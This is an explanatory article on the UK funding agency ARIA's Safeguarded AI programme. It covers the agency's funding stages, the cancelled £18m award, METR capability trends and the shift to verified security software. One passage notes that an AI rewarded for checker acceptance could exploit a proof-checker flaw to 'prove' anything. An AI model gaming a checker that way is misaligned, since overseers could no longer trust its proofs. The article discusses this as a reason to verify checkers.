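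ARIA then cancelled the £18m award and the second applications stage because AI was advancing faster than it had expected. No team had yet won money from either, so ARIA could withdraw about £26m, or 44% of the budget, without ending anyone's grant. It has since put £22m into cybersecurity projects.

### Starting with theory

Nearly everything else in the programme needed a language for world models, so ARIA began by paying people to design one. It gave applicants just under seven weeks to submit proposals and offered funding until September 2025. ARIA intended to decide in March 2025 whether to fund another year, in which one team would lead the writing of the language's final definition.

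ARIA eventually listed 22 theory projects, more than the 10 to 16 it had expected. If the £3.5m covered all of them, the average project received about £160,000. Most were at universities, but ARIA also funded independent researchers and small companies.

ARIA wanted the language to cover more than twenty kinds of model, including differential equations, several types of game, and Petri nets, which are diagrams of how items move through a process. These models also had to fit together in different ways. For example, the hospital battery described earlier might have a normal mode and an overheating mode, with rules for moving between them. It would share a boundary with the grid, where the power leaving one has to equal the power entering the other. A weather model might set the level of demand. If engineers later replaced the battery, they should have to redo only the parts of the proof that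 the change affected.

The language also had to represent a neural network with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) without treating it as a black box. That was demanding for formal verification, though the network was small by AI standards. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

ARIA asked each applicant to choose a smaller problem that a full solution would plausibly have to solve, rather than attempt the whole list. It also asked them to define success precisely enough to write down in a proof assistant such as Lean. For example, a team might promise to prove three stated properties of a new mathematical construction.

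Judging the teams was harder, because a theorem can be correct and still be no use to the programme. ARIA planned to survey the teams confidentially twice a year. The survey would ask whether others were using a team's work, whether the team was using theirs, how well it collaborated, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited by its results. ARIA described the survey as an attempt to approximate each team's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory of how much one member contributes to a group. It is the average amount a member adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the members could join.

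Suppose the language needs a theory of probability and a theory of how to combine models, and is worth 12 points with both and nothing with only one. If one team supplies each theory, each team's Shapley value is 6. Now suppose a third team produces a second, equally good theory of probability. The combination team's value rises to 8, while the two probability teams get 2 each, because either could leave without much loss. A team therefore scores higher for filling a gap than for duplicating another team's work, however good the duplicate is.

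This was a sensible way to encourage 22 groups to build one thing. But most of the people answering the survey were other theorists, who could build on one another's work for a year without producing anything a grid engineer could use. ARIA expected that test problems from the applications teams might later allow more quantitative measures, such as how many problems a method could handle, but called these speculative.

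### Ways to find mistakes sooner

Dalrymple treated each theory project as a first guess. He expected researchers to change course as often as every quarter, or even every month, if they solved a problem early or found it was badly chosen. They had to discuss any change with him, and probably with the other teams. An ordinary research grant, by contrast, can leave people finishing a project they already know is the wrong one.

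Teams also met at quarterly workshops to agree on how their work would connect. For example, if one group represented an uncertain probability as a range and another's software stored it as a single number, they could discover the mismatch within three months instead of when they tried to join the finished parts.

The early applications call was another way to find mistakes sooner. Dalrymple had moved it from last to second after outside feedback. ARIA said it would open in May 2024, but it did not appear until August.

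ARIA wanted applications from product developers, who would build something for a particular industry, and from organisations in that industry, which would give the developers information and feedback. Because the programme's tools did not exist yet, both would write models and specifications by hand, starting with simple problems and moving to harder ones. The rest of the programme would use these as benchmarks.

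The change probably came too late to affect the first decision on theory. ARIA expected the applications teams to start in November or December 2024, but the University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3*, a record of a project with the drug company AstraZeneca, gives a start date of 27 January 2025. That left about two months before ARIA was due to decide on the second year of theory, which is very little time to learn an industry's needs and turn them into mathematical test problems. The results could still guide the second year, which was due to begin in September.

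In its August 2024 call, ARIA also excluded verified software projects, which would have given the fastest feedback. It described verified software as "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper, because the rules of the programming logic already supply the world model. ARIA excluded these projects because AI researchers already saw them as possible and valuable, and said it would soon open a separate call that would accept them. The decision followed from ARIA's aim of changing what people think is possible, but it meant that the programme's first applications were in areas where a team had to model a supply chain or a power grid before it could prove anything. In 2026, ARIA made software security the focus of the applications strand.

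### Paying for plans before paying for software

The £14.2m call for proof infrastructure and interfaces was the largest after the machine-learning award, and ARIA structured it differently. ARIA would choose teams once, for 27-month projects on proof infrastructure and 30-month projects on interfaces. It would then review each project after 12 months and close any that had no viable way forward.

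The infrastructure teams had to build a system for storing models and tracking changes to them, with software to check several kinds of proof. The 12-month review tested whether the teams had established, fully and in detail, what the software needed to do, but it did not require a working checker. The interface teams had to design and test a small set of tools, such as a screen on which an expert could inspect and correct a world model.

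If the £14.2m had been spread evenly over the full period, roughly £6m would have been spent by the review. Actual spending was probably lower, since ARIA expected successful teams to grow afterwards. This was a reasonable price for avoiding the wrong software, although good requirements are little evidence that anyone can meet them. The teams were due to start in June 2025, so their reviews fell around June 2026. ARIA has not reported the results on its programme page, but in 2026 it said the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

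The machine-learning strand had the strictest selection process. ARIA offered a total of £1m to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing proposals. The teams could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice to discuss their plans. The £1m was about 6% of the value of the main award, which would go to one winner, and ARIA warned applicants that it might choose nobody.

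Proposals had to be unusually detailed about the organisation that would do the research, and ARIA allowed up to 40 pages for organisational questions compared with up to 10 for technical ones. Applicants had to explain how they would choose a board, stop future profits from corrupting the mission and keep the technology from passing to another company. They also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. Universities and for-profit companies could not host the work, but they could set up a separate non-profit with its own board to do so.

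ARIA would have awarded the £18m based on a plan, a team and an interview, without requiring a prototype. The winner would then have had only two years, starting in January 2026, to hire machine-learning researchers, create a secure workplace and deliver a method that did not yet exist. In the thesis, Dalrymple had listed as an open question whether the UK could attract strong enough people for this strand.

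### Open tools and secret training methods

ARIA required the tooling teams to make almost all their work freely available. They had to publish their writing under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, and their software under two standard open-source licences, so that users could choose either one.

Openness also mattered because Dalrymple hoped that rival countries would one day check one another's AI systems, and each country would need a checker that its own experts could inspect.

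For the machine-learning strand, Dalrymple wanted strict confidentiality agreements, controls on staff devices and protection for the trained models and most of the underlying ideas. The danger was that the method would work just as well for harmful specifications. An attacker could ask for a controller with at least a 99% chance of cutting off a hospital's power, and would also get a proof that the attack should work.

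The tools carry less of this risk, because a proof checker can confirm that a controller meets a specification but can't produce the controller. But Dalrymple hoped that AI systems would use the checker's error messages to improve their next attempt, so a good public checker also makes it easier to train an AI that finds proofs.

Applications teams could keep their products and models proprietary. ARIA asked only for permission to use their data, free of charge, in non-commercial research within the programme. Few companies would have described their supply chains in detail if competitors could read the result.

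The work on social questions moved from the secret part of the programme to the open part. Dalrymple first placed it in the machine-learning strand, as a way for the people affected by an AI system to agree on acceptable risks. In a later version of the 2024 thesis, ARIA moved it to tooling and said that several academic groups would do it and publish openly. The change was sensible because people are unlikely to accept a risk limit set by a procedure they can't examine.

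Secrecy would have prevented outside researchers, who often find the flaws in a new training method, from seeing the method. The organisation would also have had to review every request to share its work, including requests from the applications teams that depended on it.

A company might be able to show a regulator that its controller meets a specification without handing over the controller. It would use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Dalrymple mentioned this possibility in the thesis and noted that it took a lot of computing, though the amount was falling. ARIA later funded a project on privacy-preserving AI safety verification, led by Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham and Yang Zhang at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany.

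### Dates for deliverables but not for AI

By April 2025, ARIA had a schedule for how the strands would come together:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the requirements for the proof software and interfaces |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four areas |
| September 2026 | The theory teams hand over the full definition of the language |
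| August–September 2027 | The software teams finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance |
| End of 2027 | The applications teams deliver products or real pilots |

This left very little room for delay. The infrastructure teams would not receive the complete definition of the language they were implementing until 15 months into a 27-month project. The applications teams would have early versions of the tools, but only three or four months with the finished ones. A three-month delay in the definition, if it had pushed back every later step, would have taken away nearly all of their time with the finished tools.

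The schedule also required the machine-learning organisation, in addition to its own research, to approve what the software teams planned to build and maintain the code after ARIA's funding ended. When ARIA cancelled the award, other people had to take on both jobs.

Every date in the schedule is for something an ARIA-funded team would deliver, although the plan also depended heavily on what AI in general would be able to do. Dalrymple's thesis called for AI assistants near human level and AI that could search for difficult proofs, but he did not say when he expected ordinary frontier models to reach either standard, or what ARIA should do if they got there early.

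A dated capability milestone could have filled this gap. Suppose ARIA had collected 100 typical proof tasks in early 2025, and the best general-purpose model could complete 20 of them. ARIA might have forecast that by the end of 2026 such models would complete 40 and a specialised system built with the £18m would complete 70. If a general-purpose model had reached 70 by autumn 2025, ARIA would have known, by a rule it had set in advance, that the specialised system was no longer needed.

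ARIA came close to this with the machine-learning applicants. It asked them to propose a measure of progress for each technical objective, record how well existing tools scored, and forecast how the scores would change over two years, both through their own work and through general progress in AI. These were the right questions, but ARIA put them to the applicants, in the last strand to open and more than a year after the thesis. If ARIA had answered them itself in 2024, it might have seen earlier that the case for the largest award was weakening.

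Forecasts like these can easily be wrong, and a rigid rule could have ended a useful project because a model happened to do well on one set of tasks. But a missed forecast would have prompted a review. ARIA's other gates compared the teams with their own plans, so a team could pass them all while AI companies made its work unnecessary.

### What the funded teams have done

ARIA has given the most detail about SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), a project on medicines. It is run by HASH, a start-up led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains. The team then built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified the most promising places to use AI with guarantees. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

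A simple example shows why so many interviews could be useful. Suppose a hospital uses 100 doses of a drug a week, and a new order takes two weeks to arrive on average. If the hospital reorders when 200 doses remain, it has enough for the average wait but will run out whenever a delivery is late. If experienced staff can say that a delivery never takes more than three weeks, reordering at 300 doses guarantees that the drug will not run out, even though nobody knows how likely each delay is. The proof is one line of arithmetic, but establishing the three-week limit is hard, and the people who know about such limits work in supply chains.

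SAILS did most of what ARIA wanted from the first applications stage. It studied users' needs, wrote models and found companies to work with. ARIA has not reported that the project cut costs, delivered more drugs on time or proved a limit on the risk of a shortage, but the first stage did not require these results.

The University of Birmingham says its project with AstraZeneca is due to run until 30 November 2027. That is 20 months after the first applications stage was due to end. In 2026 ARIA said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress, and this team may be one of them.

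Among the theory projects, Giacobbe's *Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic* is closest to the battery proof described earlier. That proof showed that a battery would very probably fill up before it ran out, after which the task was over. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, and many useful statements of this kind have no end point. For example, an operator might want an inspection robot to keep returning to its charger for as long as it works.

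A different kind of certificate can prove this. Its score could be the robot's distance from the charger in metres, which must fall by at least half a metre a minute on average whenever the robot is away. If the operator can send the robot from the charger to anywhere within 100 metres, the trip back takes at most 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 minutes on average. Since this holds after every departure, the robot will keep returning with probability 1. The score can rise any number of times, as long as it rises on average only at the charger. This example uses standard mathematics, but a gatekeeper would need certificates for a wide range of such statements, including ones that combine several conditions.

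ARIA also funded Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematics of worst-case reasoning had influenced Dalrymple's early plan. Her project, *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, was one of at least seven theory projects that ARIA had marked as closed by September 2026. The original theory funding was due to end a year earlier, so their closure isn't evidence that they failed. Still, ARIA had stopped paying for a substantial part of the theory work by the time the language definition was due.

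The six social and institutional teams worked on questions that proofs can't settle. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studied how to combine different people's safety preferences. Even when each preference is a single number, averaging them can reward exaggeration. Suppose five groups name the highest yearly chance of a blackout they would accept, and their honest answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%. The average is 4%. If the last group says 35% instead, the average rises to 9%, close to what it wanted. The median, or middle answer, stays at 3% either way, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating. When people have to trade blackouts against bills and pollution, there is generally no rule this simple.

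Other teams in this group looked at AI that follows the law, public deliberation about AI, and better formal models of society. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations led a project on how to govern organisations that develop advanced AI. ARIA had suggested that such teams could test the governance plans of the future machine-learning organisation. About eight months after the social projects were due to begin, ARIA cancelled that organisation's funding. The work therefore lost its most obvious user, though AI companies could still adopt it.

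### Demonstrations that have not appeared

Dalrymple planned one demonstration for each strand of the programme, and by December 2026 ARIA had not reported any of them.

| Strand | Demonstration planned in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Experts who are not mathematicians use a tool to model and specify their own systems, and connect models from different fields | Work continues, with no such use reported |
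| Machine learning | A trained controller with proven limits on risk beats uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled the main award before choosing a team |
| Applications | An organisation uses a gatekeeper in real operations | Interviews, models and industrial partners, but no deployment reported |

ARIA has also not announced the single definition of the modelling language, which was due in September 2026. Its project lists mostly give titles and team leaders, so a theory team could easily have proved or published a good theorem, or built working software, that ARIA has not publicised.

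A large demonstration would be harder to overlook, because it would need several teams and an industrial partner. The software teams still have until the second half of 2027 to deliver the tooling. The other two demonstrations are much less likely to appear in their original form. ARIA no longer funds an organisation to train the controller, and it has dropped the stage in which two to four teams would have deployed a gatekeeper in industry.

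## Why ARIA cancelled two funding stages when AI progress outran its plan

In autumn 2025, Dalrymple was preparing to choose one organisation to receive £18m for machine-learning research, but had come to think he would probably choose none. He mentioned this to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked: "What if we just stop it right now?" It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the deadline for applications. He quickly agreed, and so did Gur, then chief executive, when they called him. Dalrymple recounted this in an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025.

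He didn't say when the conversation took place. ARIA's call for proposals set a deadline of 1 October, with decisions due on 17 November and a contract to be signed within four weeks after that. Unless the deadline moved, ARIA probably stopped the selection in September or early October, two or three months before it expected to sign, and explained the decision publicly in late November.

The second cancellation came in early 2026, in an undated notice that places the first decision "late last year". ARIA said it would not open the main applications stage, in which teams would have used verified AI systems in physical operations. Projects from the first stage would run to their scheduled end.

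Ammann then replaced Dalrymple as director. On 30 April 2026, ARIA wrote that he had "recently" handed over after almost three years. ARIA presented this as a normal result of fixed terms, which fits, since directors typically serve three years. Dalrymple made the first cancellation himself, and ARIA's notice about the second appears below the handover in a list that runs from newest to oldest, so the cancellations were not the work of a new director scrapping her predecessor's plan.

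### How METR measures progress

Dalrymple's main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had exceeded expectations in the same way. He was responding to a trend across four or five models.

METR's measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to try, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which we can write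 as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, and b sets how fast this chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. If h is four hours and b is 1, the curve gives an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

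Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the answers. Success on them is reasonable evidence that a model will get better at writing proofs, which a computer can also check. It is much weaker evidence that a model can turn a grid engineer's knowledge into an accurate world model.

### What the numbers showed in 2025

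METR published its first horizons in March 2025. They had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table gives some later readings, with the revised figures METR (2026) calculated in January from a larger set of tasks.

| Model | METR added it | Original 50% horizon | Revised horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 April 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
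| GPT-5 | 6 August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2025 | 2 h 2 min | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |

At the old pace, a time horizon of 56 minutes in early April would have grown to about two hours by 19 November. METR measured nearly three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is faster but not dramatically so, and the confidence interval ran from 81 minutes to almost seven hours. No single measurement could have justified the cancellation, so Dalrymple was right to rely on the trend.

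Others found the same trend less surprising. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. He had seen good arguments that horizons might already have reached eight hours by then, so he judged progress was "not much faster" than before.

The £18m award was to last two years, long enough for general-purpose models to improve greatly whether or not progress had sped up. Starting from GPT-5's 2.3 hours, the length of task they could complete would reach about 26 hours after two years if it doubled every 210 days, and about 98 hours if it doubled every 135 days. Even at the slower rate, that is an 11-fold increase. METR had published that slower trend three months before ARIA opened the £18m call, so ARIA could have seen then that the award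 would be competing with rapidly improving general models.

Two later reanalyses support relying on the rate of growth more than on exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28–47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out.

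Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling is equally hard. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Early versions of GPT-4 had horizons below ten minutes, so some of the rapid growth before 2025 was easier to achieve than it looked. But all the horizons in the table are above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes, so Fithian's criticism does little to weaken the evidence from 2025.

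### What they show now

Horizons grew even faster after the decision. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered this much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so METR could no longer measure the best models reliably.

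METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 11 to 17 times GPT-5's horizon, depending on which of METR's two figures for GPT-5 we use. This comparison is rough because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

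Models did poorly on some of the new tasks. METR asked them to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. The best one, from Claude Opus 5.5, came close to the required standard, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

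Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's measure suggests. Using data on internal tasks at OpenAI and Google, he found that METR-based estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If he is right, the gap matters a great deal for world modelling, which depends on messy information that experts may never have written down. It matters less for proofs, because a proof checker gives a clear result however messy the surrounding project is.

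ARIA was not alone in expecting slower progress. Cotra had raised her January forecast from a little under 20 hours to 24, in case growth had recently sped up, and she gave only about a one in five chance that the horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of 2026. Models had reached about a working week by November. Her underestimate makes ARIA's mistake easier to forgive, but it is also a good reason not to fix a two-year research plan around one forecast of what AI will be able to do.

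### Three reasons for changing course

ARIA attributed both cancellations to faster AI progress, but gave three different reasons why faster progress mattered.

The £18m award had become largely redundant. Dalrymple said a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, because he expected many of the abilities the team would develop to "come online soon by default". His prediction has held up well for proofs. By October 2026, Claude, a general-purpose model that no ARIA-funded organisation had trained, had proved security properties of 123 software libraries.

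The prediction is harder to assess for the rest of the machine-learning strand, because the winner was also supposed to find a general way to train controllers that come with guarantees, which METR's tasks don't test. Dalrymple said only that "many" of the abilities would arrive, and ARIA did not publish a list of those it expected to be missing.

The award was also meant to create a secure non-profit with a board committed to serving humanity. If AI companies develop the same abilities, users get them without those safeguards. Duplicating the companies' work is therefore a strong argument against funding the research, but a weaker one against funding the non-profit.

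The second reason was urgency. With less time before AI transforms society, Dalrymple wanted the programme to have an impact sooner, and he preferred information technology because its feedback loops are much faster. Engineers can test a verified firewall against attacks within weeks of building it, whereas a new grid controller needs long trials and the network operator's agreement before anyone learns whether it works.

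Whether a project is redundant and whether it will be ready in time are separate questions. If only ARIA would ever fund a method, but it would take ten years to produce results and dangerous AI is three years away, the work will be late even though it isn't redundant. Another method might be ready next year and still not deserve public money, because an AI company will produce it anyway. The £18m award did badly on both counts, whereas the main problem with physical-world applications was that they were slow. General-purpose models might make a verified grid controller easier to build, but someone would still have to persuade a grid operator to use it.

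The third reason, from ARIA's 2026 notice about the applications stage, is that a **premise had failed**. ARIA had assumed that dangerous "dual-use" AI, which can do harm as well as good, might not become openly available. The applications teams were going to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI. A developer would keep the powerful model private and supply only products with guarantees, such as a verified supply-chain planner, instead of a general-purpose chatbot that accepts any request. This reduces the risk of misuse only if people can't easily get a similarly powerful model elsewhere. If they can, the planner may still be useful, but it won't stop an attacker from using the other model.

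ARIA said that AI progress had falsified this premise, but didn't name a model or event that did so. Progress alone isn't quite enough to falsify it, because a developer can build a dangerous model and keep it private. Someone also has to release that model or one nearly as capable. ARIA's conclusion is still sensible for planning, because the locked-away approach fails if even one leading developer releases such a model.

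The premise's failure only partly justified ARIA's shift to cybersecurity. It undermined the idea that physical-world demonstrations would make AI safer by changing how companies offer it, but it did not reduce the value of a safer grid or a more reliable supply of medicines. To justify choosing cybersecurity over those benefits, ARIA also needed the argument from urgency and its view that the need for better defences was most acute in cybersecurity.

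### Where the £18m went

The cancelled £18m award was about 31% of the programme's £59m. In the second thesis, Ammann wrote that ARIA had moved the money to the tooling strand, to widen its aims and speed up delivery. Dalrymple had already explained why tools were a better investment than a specialised AI system. When general models improve, a specialised system loses its advantage, but a good proof checker becomes more valuable because the models can do more with it. AI companies could also train their models on tasks that use the tools, which would make both the models and the tools more useful.

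This is a good argument, but the tools could become redundant too. METR's measure shows AI improving fastest at well-specified software tasks, and much of the tooling strand is writing software. If a general model can soon build a proof database in a week, ARIA may not need to pay a team to spend two years on one. The parts most likely to keep their value are those that depend on human judgement and agreement, such as choosing a common language that rival organisations will trust and finding ways for people to spot a bad specification.

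The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Without the two cancelled stages, ARIA's plans from 2024 and 2025 came to about £30m. Adding £18m for tooling and the £22m that ARIA later awarded to eight cybersecurity projects brings the total to about £70m, £11m more than the £59m budget. ARIA may have moved some of the £18m again, this time to cybersecurity, or spent less than planned on earlier work. If the earlier work cost what ARIA had planned, only about £7m extra was left for tooling.

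### What staging saved

ARIA had budgeted £1m for the first-stage machine-learning proposals. The teams' plans might help them elsewhere, but for ARIA, most of this money paid for delaying the £18m commitment. Applicants had also spent their own time writing long proposals and looking for other funders. ARIA had offered £5.4m for the first stage of the applications work, which continued.

In return, ARIA kept control of about £26m. If it had awarded the £18m a year earlier, it could still have changed the milestones or ended the grant, but it would have been dealing with a new organisation that had staff, a secure workplace and other funders. ARIA was partly lucky that machine learning was the last strand to open, so the evidence arrived just before the contract.

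Stopping immediately saved less than the full £18m, because Dalrymple already thought he would probably reject every applicant. If there was a 40% chance that he would have changed his mind, stopping saved £7.2m on average, plus several weeks of work for reviewers and shortlisted teams. But the decision depended on general AI progress, which the applicants had to forecast, and if ARIA stopped before the deadline, it did so without reading most of their forecasts.

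No published rule required the decision. ARIA had said it would judge proposals on technical ability, organisational structure, motivation and benefit to the UK. None of these criteria covered whether the research was still needed, and Dalrymple's surprise that he could simply stop suggests there was no private rule either. ARIA reconsidered the whole strand at a stage designed to compare applicants. This was good judgement, and unusually quick for a public body. But it depended on a director willing to say that his own largest award had lost its purpose, and on colleagues who took him seriously.

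The proof-infrastructure and interface teams did have a "go/no-go" review set in advance, listed in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of their funding call. But that review tested the teams against their own plans, so ARIA would again have to notice for itself if general-purpose models were about to make the teams' software unnecessary.

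## What the programme funds now: proof tools and verified security software

The remaining programme is based on Ammann's argument in the May 2026 thesis that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but people's ability to check that software has not kept pace. Her supporting example is more modest than the claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

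Even that example leaves a large gap. Verifying the seL4 microkernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, proving 16,000 lines correct would take about 46 person-years. This overstates the problem, because a kernel is harder to verify than most software, but even a tenth of that effort would be more than four person-years of checking for a few weeks of writing.

Ammann's remedy is to have AI agents prove their work correct as they produce it. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its funding for the tools this requires, but was still looking for teams to apply AI provers to real software, starting with cybersecurity.

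### A database that accepts only proven facts

People who write formal proofs usually keep them in text files, as programmers do with code. Ammann thinks text files will not suit large numbers of AI agents working on the same proofs, because those proofs could be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. She wants a store that holds programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, each linked to the definitions it uses. She describes a planned design, not finished software.

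The hospital battery from earlier holds 20 blocks of charge and loses at most one a minute. Suppose one agent proves that a full battery lasts at least 20 minutes, while another learns that engineers will install a smaller battery and changes the capacity to 18. If the two edits are in different text files, ordinary version-control software will merge them without warning, and the false theorem will stay in the project until someone rechecks it. Ammann's store would reject the merge and identify the theorem that no longer holds.

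Many databases already enforce simple rules, such as not letting an account balance fall below zero. The store would do the same for mathematics by accepting a theorem only with a valid proof. After a change, it would recheck only the theorems affected. If it held a million theorems and each took a tenth of a second to check, rechecking them all would take 28 hours. If the battery's capacity changed and only 200 theorems depended on it, rechecking those would take 20 seconds.

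Speed matters because the agents would work in parallel. A thousand agents that each submit a proof every ten seconds produce 100 proofs a second, ten times what one checker could handle at the same speed. Ammann therefore wants many checkers running close to the AI models, and each agent working on its own copy of the store and sharing its changes later. Separate copies make merging harder. In the battery example, each agent's change is valid in its own copy, and the contradiction appears only when the copies are merged.

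The checker also has to be correct. If a flaw lets it accept a proof that 0 = 1, an AI can use the flaw to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. An AI that tries millions of proofs and gets a reward whenever the checker accepts one could find such a flaw without intending to deceive. Ammann therefore included proof checkers among the software worth verifying in the 2026 call for security projects.

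The store also needs the common modelling language that the theory teams are still developing. ARIA lists 15 of the 22 theory projects as active. Many of them use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. Ammann is betting that it can provide one foundation for circuits, computer programs and Petri nets, because all three consist of objects connected under fixed rules.

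Her reading list includes an April 2026 paper by two of the theory leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining Lyapunov functions. Engineers use these scores, which are similar to the battery's danger score, to prove a system is stable. If they can combine the scores for a battery and a generator into a valid score for both, they don't have to prove a whole grid stable at once.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

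Nobody will read most of these proofs. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries, described earlier, ran to 180 million lines, which would take a person almost six years to read at one line a second without a break. If the checker is sound, people can safely skip the proofs, but they still need to read the specifications.

One of the systems ARIA suggested verifying involves WireGuard, which encrypts connections between computers. Companies often add a "control plane" that decides which devices can connect and sends them the necessary keys. Suppose a team specifies that the control plane must send a server's address and key only to devices that currently have permission. An AI then writes the software and proves that it always obeys this rule.

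On Monday, a company gives a laptop permission to use the payroll server. The control plane sends the laptop the server's details and tells the server to accept the laptop. On Tuesday, a thief steals the laptop and the company withdraws the laptop's permission. The control plane sends the laptop nothing more, as the specification requires. But the laptop still has Monday's details and the server still accepts it, so the thief can read the payroll.

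The proof is correct, so rechecking it would not reveal the problem. If the company relied on the proof and stopped auditing who had access, it might even be worse off than with unproven software.

The team could add a rule that every server must stop accepting a device within 60 seconds of the company withdrawing permission. But a server that has lost contact with the control plane won't receive notice of the withdrawal. To make the rule provable, the team could require servers to reject all connections after 60 seconds without contact. That would lock out the thief, but it would also lock out the whole payroll department whenever the control plane failed. Even with a better prover, the company would still have to decide whether the added security is worth that disruption.

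The interface teams are supposed to help people find and make such decisions. Ammann wants tools that turn informal goals into formal specifications and back, and that look for surprising cases and hidden assumptions. In the WireGuard example, a tool could show the manager a short sequence of events that the specification allows, in which the company grants permission and then withdraws it, but the laptop still connects. Most managers would see the problem immediately, even if they couldn't read the formal rule.

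This works only if the tool picks the right sequence out of a huge number of harmless ones. It is also harder when the relevant knowledge is spread across several people or nobody has written it down. Ammann wants a small human team to direct and audit a much larger group of agents, so the tools have to save people's attention without hiding anything they need to see.

### The helicopter that attackers could not break

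The main precedent for the security work is HACMS, a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and whose verified helicopter software withstood attacks by experts. Ammann cited it in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter in SoTA Letters encouraging teams to apply for ARIA funding.

The seL4 kernel shows how a small proof can protect a much larger system. A kernel controls which memory and devices each program can use. If an attacker takes over the software for a helicopter's camera, a correct kernel can keep the attacker away from the flight controls. This holds even if the camera software is full of bugs, so nobody has to prove anything about that software. DARPA's attackers started with privileged access, so they tested this internal separation as well as the outer defences.

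HACMS showed that the method can work, but not that ordinary organisations could afford it. The CompCert compiler, another well-known success, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Because they required so much work, formal methods remained a tool for specialists, as Ammann admits in the letter.

The letter also explains why she prefers proofs to finding and fixing bugs one at a time. AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install each fix, often on old systems that they can't easily switch off. Each fix removes one bug, and nobody knows how many remain. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

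In the call for proposals, Ammann went further and argued that proofs could give defenders the advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a computer. Such attacks make code do something its designers didn't intend, so a proof that the code does only what they intended leaves attackers no such flaw to exploit.

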